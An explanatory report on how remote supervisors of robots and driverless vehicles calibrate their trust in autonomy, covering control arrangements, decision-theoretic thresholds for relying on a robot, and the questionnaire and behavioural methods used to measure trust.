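# Trust calibration in the supervision of remote robots: how operators decide when to rely on autonomy, and what this does to collaboration

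## What does the supervisor of a remote robot do, and what is trust in that role?

Drones, delivery robots and robot arms now do much of their work by themselves while a person supervises them remotely. This supervisor, or operator, can interrupt the robot's autonomy to steer or redirect it, which researchers call a takeover. Trust calibration is how well the supervisor's trust in the robot matches what the robot can do in the current situation. When trust is poorly calibrated, supervisors fail to help robots that need it, or steer robots that would have managed by themselves.

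Supervising a remote robot can be ordinary work. *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, published by Human Progress, quotes the news site Rest of World on an office in Manila where around 60 people monitor robots that restock shelves in Japan. When a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover the can. Telexistence, the Tokyo startup that makes the robots, describes a load of about 1,000 drinks a day. Its software recognises the products on the shelf, calculates where to grip a bottle and plans the arm's path. If restocking fails, the system switches to remote human control. According to Slashdot's October 2025 summary of the same story, humans intervene about 4 percent of the time. If that means 4 percent of drinks, they intervene about 40 times a day.

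Suppose an arm stops with its gripper above a row of bottles. The software may be computing a new grip, and the arm will move again in a few seconds. Or it may have misjudged the bottle and be about to knock it over. The worker has little information beyond the camera picture. Putting on the headset takes time and leaves the other robots unwatched, but if the worker waits, the arm may knock another item to the floor.

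### Who decides what

The worker has this choice only because engineers can divide control of a robot between people and software, and they have several ways to do so.

In direct teleoperation, the human decides every movement. A controller sends signals to the robot's motors, and a display shows what the robot's sensors pick up. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Xu (2016) counts this among the oldest ways of working with robots.

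In shared control the human and the software both issue commands at the same moment, and the robot carries out a combination. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the software's command. If the human steers 10 degrees left, the software computes 4 degrees left and α is 0.5, the robot turns 7 degrees left. When α is 0, the human teleoperates the robot directly.

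Under supervisory control, the robot carries out the task itself while the human monitors it, sets goals and steps in when needed. The term is broad. Xu points out that a drone's supervisor might name an area to survey, place waypoints on a map or fly the drone manually.

In mixed-initiative control, either the software or the human can change how they share control. The software can request help when its confidence drops, and the human can step in unasked. With the shelf-stocking robots, at least the software can start a change, since a failed restocking attempt triggers the switch to a human.

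The term "shared autonomy" can be confusing because many roboticists use it for the blending of commands, but Xu uses it for arrangements in which human and robot take turns.

Xu studies a narrower arrangement, the "supervisor-worker" team. Software on board the robot reads the camera and sends commands to the motors. The supervisor watches and can send commands of the same low-level kind, such as steering and speed. The supervisor's commands always take priority, and the robot executes them without checking whether they are sensible. In the formula, α is 0 while the supervisor is sending commands and 1 otherwise. Xu lists several reasons for intervening. The robot may be performing badly, or the supervisor may want it to do something else. The robot may also have met a limit of its programming. For example, a drone that cannot fly straight into a strong headwind may still make progress if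 a human flies it in a snaking line. Xu chose low-level commands partly because they form a continuous stream, from which a robot can estimate its supervisor's trust during the task.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) aims to clarify the terms used for road vehicles. In robotics, a "teleoperator" is the remote machine, but in research on road vehicles it is the person. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, does not use the term "teleoperation" because its meaning varies across the literature.

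Shi and colleagues distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by what the vehicle does with the human's input. Driving software senses the vehicle's surroundings, plans a path and acts on the plan through steering, throttle and brakes. If the human's input goes straight to the acting stage, the human is driving remotely. If it feeds only the sensing or planning stage, the vehicle still drives itself and the human is giving remote assistance. The distinction doesn't depend on which controls the human uses. A remote worker might turn a steering wheel to show that a dark patch on the road is a shadow, and the software could use that information without copying the movement. Remote driving is teleoperation in the ordinary sense, while remote assistance is a kind of supervisory control in which the human supplies a fact or a permission.

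German law has used such a division since 2021. The "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle may approve or suggest a manoeuvre but need not watch continuously. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and can refuse it, so the priority is the reverse of that in Xu's team. Remote driving became legal on German public roads in December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years.

In the United States, assistance is the norm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected answers from seven companies about their remote staff. Nearly all stressed that their staff do not drive, though Tesla said its staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour. All said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But on January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was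 a school bus with active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, but the car had been right to stop and went on because of the agent's mistake.

### What distance adds

A remote supervisor depends on what the robot's cameras face and what the network delivers, while someone standing next to the robot can look behind it or hear a wheel spin. Xu lists poor visibility, unexpected obstacles and intermittent communication as difficulties that arise with robots but not with spam filters or grammar checkers. The video from one of Xu's drones arrived with heavy transmission noise.

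Supervisors also have to work with delay, which averages about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way, according to figures companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return, a total of 380 milliseconds without counting the time the operator needs to think. The Senate report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can already make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a vehicle travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and about 4 metres at 30. No study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. Delay affects a stopped car waiting for an answer less than a moving one, though a late picture can still lead to a wrong answer.

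The supervisor's ignorance of why a robot misbehaves is harder to fix with a better network. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a widely viewed video in which a sidewalk robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Viewers might well have blamed a broken sensor or a careless remote driver. The company, Serve Robotics, said that nobody was steering and that the safety system had put the robot in the man's way. That system predicts where pedestrians want to go so that the robot can yield. A wrong guess about the cause matters because a broken sensor is a reason to distrust the robot everywhere, while a flaw in how it yields is a reason to watch it near people.

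Distance may also affect trust directly. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) surveys experiments in which people trusted a robot in the same room more than one they saw on a screen. Xu found that supervisors of a simulated drone reacted notably differently from people riding in an autonomous car. Results from one setting therefore may not apply to the other.

### From process plants to streets

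Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, gave supervisory control its usual definition, in which people program a computer from time to time and keep receiving information from it while the computer runs the control loop. In 1975 he suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other, as Lee and See recount in *Trust in automation* (2004), the review from which most later work takes its definitions. Bonnie Muir took up the idea in the 1980s, wrote about the calibration of trust in machines and tested operators on simulated process plants. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled automatically or by hand (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). From the way participants responded to faults, they proposed that the choice between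 automatic and manual control depends on the operator's trust in the automation and confidence in doing the job by hand.

Unlike a pasteurization plant, a remote robot moves through places that nobody has arranged for it, where a mistake can damage property or hurt someone and the operator may get the blame. Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and their colleagues studied trust in remotely operated search-and-rescue robots. Xu followed with four studies of drones, wheeled robots and a car, with 112 participants in all. Remote supervision has since become commercial, and each operator is now responsible for many more machines. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Nobody can watch 43 cars at once, so agents leave the vehicles alone by default and use their judgement mainly when a vehicle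 requests help.

### Trust and its neighbours

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A supervisor would not need to trust a robot if they knew exactly what it would do, or if its failure had no consequences. A remote supervisor is rarely in physical danger, but a failure can still disrupt the task, endanger other people or expose the supervisor to blame.

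Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See object that this mixes trust up with the other factors that affect behaviour. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, and reliance, the observable act of leaving the task to the robot, is a behaviour. Xu makes the same distinction between the "degree of trust" and the "act of trust".

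Distinguishing trust from reliance is useful because a busy supervisor may rely on a robot without trusting it much. Someone in charge of twenty delivery robots may doubt that one of them can handle a crosswalk, yet leave it alone because another is stuck on a kerb. Lee and See also mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on.

Reliability is the probability that a robot succeeds at a given task under given conditions. Unlike trust, it is a property of the robot, and trust can stay the same even when reliability drops sharply. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Because reliability depends on conditions, an average can mislead a supervisor. The Seoul delivery robots that Rojas describes covered 99.2 percent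 of their distance without human intervention, needing help for about 8 metres in every kilometre. But Rojas reports that interventions on sidewalk robots cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles, so a supervisor who applies the 99.2 percent figure to a crosswalk expects too much of the robot.

Self-confidence is the supervisor's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. Suppose two workers in Manila trust the arm equally, but one is skilled with the joysticks and takes over at the first sign of trouble, while the other started last week and waits. Trust alone cannot explain this difference, so Lee and Moray needed self-confidence as well. How much trust should be enough to rely on the robot also depends on the supervisor's self-confidence.

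Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A supervisor might trust a robot at a junction because it has crossed there a hundred times, because she knows how it detects cars, or because its makers intended it for such streets. A camera feed shows mostly performance, and having seen the robot cross one junction is little help to her when it reaches a new one.

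### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust is trust above what the robot's reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See call it "distrust") is trust below it. Overtrust corresponds to misuse, which means relying on automation when one should not. In Lee and See's example, the crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Undertrust corresponds to disuse, which means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused automated controllers.

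Rezaei Khavas treats misuse as the result of overtrust and disuse as the result of undertrust. Lee and See more cautiously say that inappropriate reliance depends only in part on how well trust matches the automation's capabilities. Their caution seems right for remote work, because an overloaded supervisor can misuse a robot she does not trust at all. A bad decision also does not show what attitude led to it. Undertrust in the car's caution may explain the agent's "No" in Austin, but a poor picture or a slip would have produced the same answer.

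Misuse is the more visible failure because it ends in collisions and groundings. Disuse mostly affects staffing, because a supervisor who steps in at every pause cannot look after many robots. According to Rojas, one operator in Seoul could go from two or three robots to more than 20 only as remote interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of their original level.

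## How much trust would be the right amount?

A supervisor with calibrated trust has an accurate idea of how likely a robot is to succeed. Whether she should then rely on it also depends on the benefit of success, the harm from failure and her alternatives. Decision theory combines these three factors into a threshold, the lowest probability of success at which leaving the task to the robot is the better choice.

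### The threshold for relying on a robot

Let p be the probability that the robot succeeds, S the value of a success, F the value of a failure, and A the value of the best alternative, such as doing the task by hand. Relying on the robot is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the supervisor should rely on it when

pS + (1 − p)F > A

As long as a success is worth more than a failure, this rearranges to

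p > (A − F) / (S − F)

Two experiments led from Michigan State University gave participants explicit scores, so they show how far this threshold can move. This report calculates the thresholds below from those scores, and they are not results from the papers.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The supervisor could let the robot try, or interrupt it and collect the object with a joystick. A successful attempt scored 3 points (S = 3), a failed one lost 4 (F = −4), and an interruption scored 0 (A = 0). The supervisor should therefore let the robot try if its chance of success is above the threshold of 4/7, or about 57%.

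The robot could also ask for help, in which case the human collected the object and the team scored 1 point. Setting A to 1 raises the threshold to 5/7, so the robot should ask if its chance of success is below about 71%. At 65%, the robot should ask, but if it tries anyway, the supervisor should let it.

The second experiment, in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated hospital. Participants could send a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steer it to the rooms by hand. A successful autonomous delivery scored 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery always scored 30. The threshold above which autonomy scores more on average is therefore a success rate of 130/150, or about 87%.

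| Choice | Success | Failure | Alternative | Rely if p is above | Robot's actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor lets the arm try, or interrupts | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.97 (clear path), 0.75 (obstructed) |
| Robot tries, or asks for help | +3 | −4 | +1 | 0.71 | 0.97 (clear path), 0.75 (obstructed) |
| Worker sends the robot, or steers it | +50 | −100 | +30 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both experiments include a robot that succeeds 75% of the time, but the right decision about it differs. At an obstructed shelf, the supervisor should let it try. In the hospital, sending it earns 12.5 points on average and steering it earns 30, so a participant who cared only about the score should never have sent it. Participants sent it about half the time even when the researchers' model put their trust at its lower level. If a failed delivery had lost 20 points instead of 100, it would have been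 right to send any robot that succeeds more than about 71% of the time, including this one.

This may be partly why researchers have not found one level of reliability at which people stop using automation. Lee and See cite estimates of 60%, 70% and 90% for the reliability below which trust drops quickly. They conclude that no single figure exists, because trust depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on what people expected.

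Whether the robot should ask for help also depends on its supervisor. At an obstructed shelf, an attempt is worth 1.25 points on average if the supervisor allows it, while asking for help is worth 1 point. If she interrupts more than a fifth of these attempts, their average value drops below 1 point and the robot does better by asking. Mangalindan and colleagues later tested a robot that asks for help at such shelves when it estimates that trust is low.

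Both sets of scores assume that a human who takes control never fails. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis of who should handle failure detection, is more careful. Its method needs the rates of missed failures and false alarms for the human as well as the automation, along with the costs and benefits of each outcome and how often failures occur in the first place. The same idea carries over to robots. Suppose the human succeeds with probability h and manual control costs c in time and effort. If success and failure are worth the same whoever does the task, the threshold becomes

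p > h − c / (S − F)

With the hospital's values for S and F, a worker who succeeds 90% of the time and rates the effort of steering at 15 points should send any robot that succeeds more than 80% of the time.

Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) made a similar point without algebra in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, arguing that people should calibrate their trust in robots instead of maximising it. They noted that a robot may be poor at a subtask but still better at it than the human. In another of their examples, a soldier might always send a robot to dispose of a bomb, however confident she is of disarming it herself, because how bad a failure is depends on who fails.

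In the formula, the supervisor's self-confidence is her estimate of h. If she overrates her skill, she will set the threshold too high and reject a robot whose reliability she has judged correctly. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own and exactly equal to it.

Some errors in trust don't change the supervisor's decision. A supervisor who believes that the grocery robot succeeds 70% of the time at clear shelves is 27 percentage points too low, but she still correctly lets it try. A hospital worker who puts the delivery robot's success rate at 88% is only 13 percentage points too high, but the error pushes her estimate over the threshold, and she loses 17.5 points per delivery. Calibration therefore matters most when the robot's reliability is close to the threshold, or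 when a mistaken belief is on the wrong side of it.

### Right on average, wrong in each place

So far p has been one number for each situation, and the supervisor has known which situation she is in. Besides calibration, Lee and See define resolution and specificity, which describe how coarse or fine her trust is. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the robot can do changes her trust only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With functional specificity, she trusts the robot's navigation, say, separately from its gripper. With temporal specificity, her trust rises and falls as the robot's capability does, including when the surroundings change.

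Suppose an inspection robot does 75% of its tasks in the open, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and 25% in tunnels, where it succeeds 40% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 81%. A supervisor who expects 81% everywhere is right on average, but she underestimates the robot in the open and expects about twice its actual success rate in tunnels.

How many points she loses through this belief depends on the stakes. Under the grocery scores, 81% is above the 57% threshold, so she lets the robot try everywhere. This is misuse in the tunnels, where she loses an average of 1.2 points per task and would have lost none by interrupting. Under the hospital scores, 81% is below the 87% threshold, so she always steers by hand. This is disuse in the open, where she earns 30 points per task and the robot would have averaged 42.5.

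A supervisor can notice that the robot's reliability differs between open ground and tunnels, but have too little resolution for this to change her decisions. If she expects 84% reliability in the open and 73% in tunnels, she has the order right and her average is still 81%, but she makes exactly the same decisions as the supervisor who sees no difference.

People can do better than this, at least in some settings. Lee and See report that when one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. They also cite work in which training improved air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids whose reliability varied with the situation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns explainable AI, concludes that efforts to improve trust should help users recognise when reliability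 is high or low and adapt accordingly. Raising or lowering the inspection robot supervisor's average trust would not help her much, since it is already correct.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this problem in people who receive advice from an AI system. It first criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, because this judges a decision by its outcome. Under that definition, a supervisor has "over-relied" on the inspection robot if it fails in the open, even though a 95% chance of success was well worth taking.

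Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected score. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They divide the points a person loses relative to the rational decision-maker into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

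Their framework adapts easily to the inspection robot. Under the hospital scores, the best supervisor relies on the robot in the open, which is 75% of tasks, and steers it in tunnels. She averages 39.4 points. A supervisor who relies on it for the same share of tasks but picks them at random averages 23.9 points, less than the 30 she would get by always steering. Her loss is all discrimination loss, because she relies on the robot the right amount but doesn't choose the right tasks. A supervisor who always steers falls 9.4 points short of the best, and all of that is reliance loss.

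### Is calibration the right goal?

The usual payoffs leave out the operator's effort. *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* shows why an aid "can (and should) go unused", because the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it can outweigh the benefit. Saving effort can also be a reason to use the robot. In the hospital experiment, participants lost no points by steering, but it took time, and Mangalindan and colleagues paid each of them $12 whatever they chose. Sending the robot was the right choice for a participant who valued the time saved at more than 17.5 points per delivery, so some of what looks like overtrust in that experiment could have been impatience.

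Monitoring takes effort too. Suppose a supervisor who watches the grocery robot can spot every coming failure and stop it, so that she scores 0 instead of losing 4 points. Watching then saves, on average, 0.12 points per attempt at a clear shelf and 1 point per attempt at an obstructed one. If she has several robots, she should mostly watch those at obstructed shelves, and she will sometimes miss a failure elsewhere. Lee and See mention that lapses in monitoring may occur because operators balance the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. If so, a missed failure doesn't prove that an operator trusted the robot too much.

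A defender of calibration can answer that the formula should account for effort and attention, as c does above. That seems right, but researchers then have to measure them. A study that only compares trust with reliability can show that a supervisor's belief is wrong, but not that her decision is wrong.

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study human-machine teamwork, make a more basic criticism, arguing that designers should begin with interdependence, meaning the ways the human and the robot need or can use each other's help. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, Verhagen and colleagues describe relationships ranging from complete independence to those in which the human and the machine can carry out an action together but neither has the skills or resources to do it alone.

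A choice between reliance and takeover leaves out joint work. In a tunnel, the supervisor might mark a safe path on the camera picture and leave the steering to the robot. If this raised the robot's success rate from 40% to 90%, a task would average 35 points under the hospital scores. That is far better than the average loss of 40 points when the robot goes in alone. It also beats the 30 points for steering by hand, if marking the path takes less than 5 points of effort. The threshold rule can include this option by counting it as the best alternative. But the supervisor can choose it only if an engineer has built it, and improving her trust would not reveal that it was missing. Johnson and Bradshaw's argument is strongest as advice to designers. Once the robot is in use, its supervisor still has to judge how likely each option is to work.

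Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question whether most decisions are well enough defined for calibration to make sense. They argue that calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a fixed set of goals and options. They call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" and ill-defined ones "large-world". In their example, a hiker follows correct advice about which path is shorter, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The advice deserved trust, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

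Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that calibration just needs a better formal definition, such as Guo and colleagues' framework. They answer that such a definition works only when the options and payoffs are already known. The threshold rule has the same limit. But they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much remote supervision comes close to that. For example, a robot either puts the bottle on the shelf or drops it. A delivery robot on a crowded sidewalk is a harder case. When the robot in Los Angeles kept moving into the path of a man's mobility scooter, an on-time delivery would hardly have made the trip a success. Someone has to decide how much the man's inconvenience counts before anyone can say how far to trust the robot.

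Benk and Sokol also object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how frequently people follow the AI. This is a problem because the threshold for relying on a robot differs between settings. Two supervisors may both believe, correctly, that their robot succeeds 75% of the time, yet the one at the obstructed grocery shelf lets it try and the one in the hospital steers it by hand. Their trust is identical and well calibrated, but a count of how often they rely on the robot would put one at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom.

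Asking people directly avoids this confusion, but according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, many studies ask for a single overall rating of trust, which cannot show whether trust follows capability from case to case. The paper instead collects repeated judgements and compares them with the system's performance on each case. For the inspection robot, the supervisor would be asked about the open ground and the tunnels separately, since one overall answer of 81% would look perfect.

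## How is a supervisor's trust measured?

A supervisor's trust is an attitude, so researchers can only infer it. They ask her about it, watch how she uses the robot, or record signals from her body. Some let people bet on the robot's success, and others fit a model that estimates trust from behaviour. Factors other than trust affect all of these measures. Her rating also depends on how the question is worded and when she answers it, and whether she takes over from the robot also depends on her workload and how serious a failure would be.

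### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust in research on robots, according to Rezaei Khavas. Participants work with a robot and then rate a list of statements about it, and the researchers usually average the ratings into a trust score. Questionnaires are easy to use, but participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. People also report more trust in an imagined situation than they show when something is at risk.

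Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, identified 62 different questionnaires on trust in machines. They found no published test of quality for 24% of the questionnaires, and only Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items, for another 24%. A high alpha suggests that the items belong together, but not that they measure trust. Questions about how modern a robot looks could also have a high alpha. About a third of the 173 experiments they reviewed used a questionnaire that the experimenters had made themselves, which makes results hard to compare.

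Bonnie Muir wrote the earliest questionnaire on trust in machines. Its nine questions cover overall trust, the machine's predictability and dependability, and the operator's faith that it will cope in future. The early experiments that used the questionnaire had only 6 to 12 participants each. Razin and Feigh report that the questionnaire responds weakly to changes in trust during an interaction and that researchers have rarely tested its validity. They no longer recommend it.

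The most widely used trust questionnaire, usually called the Jian scale, comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Participants rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, some positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and others negative, such as "The system is deceptive".

The scale's developers grouped words related to trust by how close in meaning 30 students judged them to be, once for trust between people and once for trust between people and machines. Razin and Feigh point out that the scale's final statements come from the groups for trust between people. In the groups for machines, "integrity" is no longer close to "honour", so a participant who agrees that a robot "has integrity" may mean only that it is soundly built. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale,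 notes that the developers tested single words, although the scale consists of full statements. It is unclear whether anyone tested those statements during development.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the survey skews towards positive ratings. Researchers who treat any score above the midpoint as a sign of trust may therefore overestimate how much people trust the robot. The skew is less of a problem when comparing two robots, because it should raise both scores.

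More recent evidence is more favourable to the scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 540 people in two studies read descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. They gave higher scores to systems that performed well or acted with integrity, and their scores predicted whether they intended to use the system. But participants only read about a system and stated their intentions, whereas a supervisor with a robot stuck at a kerb has to act. The result therefore supports the scale as a measure of attitude but does not show that it predicts takeovers.

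The same paper introduces a short version with three statements: the participant is confident in the AI assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the participant can trust it. Its alpha is 0.97. Razin and Feigh regard values above 0.95, or even 0.9, as a sign that items repeat each other. The short version is quick enough to use several times during a task, but it may measure little more than a single question about trust would.

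Researchers often alter the Jian scale to suit their studies. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing the components of a validated questionnaire can undo the validation. Even the three-item version replaces "the system" with "the AI assistant". Using "the robot" instead is probably safe, but also dropping the negative statements makes it a new questionnaire.

Three other questionnaires were designed for robots. Experts checked that the items in one of them, Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2013), covered the whole concept of trust. Razin and Feigh found that other researchers often cite this scale but rarely use it. They also say it has too few questions about whether the robot shares the user's goals, so the answers to those questions merge with the answers about the robot's capability.

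Yagoda and Gillan's 37-item *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* is the closest fit to remote work. One item reads "The signal/bandwidth is dependable", and others cover the sensor data, the navigation and the user interface. This lets a researcher separate trust in the robot from trust in the network. However, more than a dozen items concern the human team, including its planning and leadership. A supervisor who trusts the robot completely but has unreliable colleagues could have a low total score, so the answers to individual items are more useful than the total.

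The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) measures moral trust as well as capacity trust. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, divide capacity trust into two dimensions, reliable and capable, and moral trust into two more, sincere and ethical. Participants rate an agent on 16 words or phrases, such as "predictable", "skilled", "candid" and "has integrity". According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), the developers cut the list from 62 items but did not report a test of its validity. Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* reports a separate experiment with 798 participants, which tested whether the four dimensions pick up different gains and losses in trust. They present the results as evidence that people distinguish between the dimensions.

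When Razin and Feigh combined results from many questionnaires, overall trust correlated almost as strongly with moral trust, the belief that a machine would follow rules and norms (0.40), as with the belief that it was capable (0.47). The belief in capability was more clearly linked to the intention to use the machine. A supervisor might well believe that a delivery robot can reach the customer but doubt that it will treat pedestrians considerately on the way, and a questionnaire about performance alone would not measure that doubt.

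### Ratings during the task

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire after the task, so one rating covers a whole run of successes and failures. That rating may mostly reflect the last few minutes. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 experiments, cites Lee and Moray's finding that the events just before a rating affect it most.

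Researchers can instead ask for a rating every minute or two and plot the answers against time. The area under the trust curve then summarises the whole run. If T₀, T₁ and so on up to Tₙ are the ratings and Δt is the time between them, a simple way to calculate the area is

AUTC = Δt × [(T₀ + T₁)/2 + (T₁ + T₂)/2 + … + (Tₙ₋₁ + Tₙ)/2]

Dividing the area by the length of the run gives average trust. Suppose three supervisors each watch a robot for 10 minutes and rate their trust from 0 to 10 every two minutes:

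| Run | 0 min | 2 min | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min | 10 min | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Early failure, then recovery | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 51 |
| Steady decline | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 51 |

In the second run, the area is 2 × (5.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 + 5.5 + 6.5) = 51. A single rating at the end would be 7 in both of the first two runs, though one supervisor spent several minutes ready to take over. The area differs between these two runs, but it is 51 in both the second and third, where one supervisor is regaining trust and the other is losing it. Researchers therefore need to look at the curve as well as the area.

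In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco compares trust ratings taken during a run with surveys taken after it, in experiments with remotely operated robots whose reliability dropped at different points. The ratings during the run showed that early drops affected trust differently from middle or late ones. Yanco warns that a survey after the run can hide this difference, because people remember the beginning and the end best. The samples were small, with 12 participants in one experiment and 16 in another.

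Frequent ratings distract the supervisor, who can't watch the robot while answering a question. In Yanco's experiments, reporting trust was a secondary task, and operators' pay depended partly on completing such tasks. Being asked may also make the supervisor consider whether the robot deserves her trust, and so change her answer. A single question keeps the interruption short, and in one shared-control study such ratings correlated closely with the MDMT. But Razin and Feigh note that answers to a single question vary more between askings than scores on longer questionnaires do, so a one-point drop may not reflect a loss of trust.

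### What supervisors do

Researchers can record a supervisor's behaviour without interrupting them. The simplest measure is the takeover rate, the number of takeovers divided by the number of opportunities to take over. Researchers must first decide which interventions to count. The shelf-stocking robots in Japan switch control to a worker automatically when they fail, so counting those switches as takeovers would treat the robot's failures as evidence of the worker's distrust.

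Another measure is the share of time the robot spends in autonomy, which depends on both the number and the length of takeovers. One supervisor might take over once in an hour for six minutes, and another twelve times for 30 seconds each. Both leave the robot in autonomy 90% of the time, but the second interrupts its work about every five minutes.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues looked for signs of falling trust that a robot could detect by itself. They reanalysed an experiment in which participants operated a real robot on a slalom course and could switch between full autonomy and shared control. The robot's reliability dropped for part of each run. After every navigation error, an audio warning gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. The researchers measured how long participants took to switch modes after a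 warning, and how many warnings they had received since their last switch.

Response time can be measured only for switches that followed a warning, which were 39 of the 400. It is also unclear whether a slow response indicates trust, because participants who had accumulated more warnings responded more slowly and reported lower trust on the Jian scale. Kaniarasu and colleagues consider both response time and the number of warnings promising measures, but their data better support the number of warnings, which correlated with trust (−0.40). They report no significant correlation between response time and trust.

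The participants who received more warnings spent more time in full autonomy, despite trusting the robot less. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these participants could no longer tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode. Measuring trust by time in autonomy would have wrongly ranked them as more trusting than the others.

High workload can also raise reliance without raising trust, because a busy supervisor has less time to take over from a robot she doubts. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on a system when their workload increased. In Yanco's experiments, feedback also changed reliance, making operators switch modes more often and choose between them better, with no difference in trust. To infer trust from takeovers, researchers therefore have to keep workload, payoffs and available information the same, or measure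 them too.

Another behaviour to measure is checking the robot's work, which can reveal doubts that never lead to a takeover. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which participants supervised four drones that identified targets in images. Participants could review an image before deciding whether the drone was right. In one condition, three drones were always right and the fourth was right 70% of the time.

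Participants who knew each drone's accuracy checked the faulty one more often and rated their trust in it much lower. They also checked the three perfect drones more, and trusted them less, than participants whose drones were all perfect. Participants without this information showed no significant differences in trust between the drones. The ratings and the checks followed a similar pattern, which makes both more believable. They may diverge in a busier job with less time for checks.

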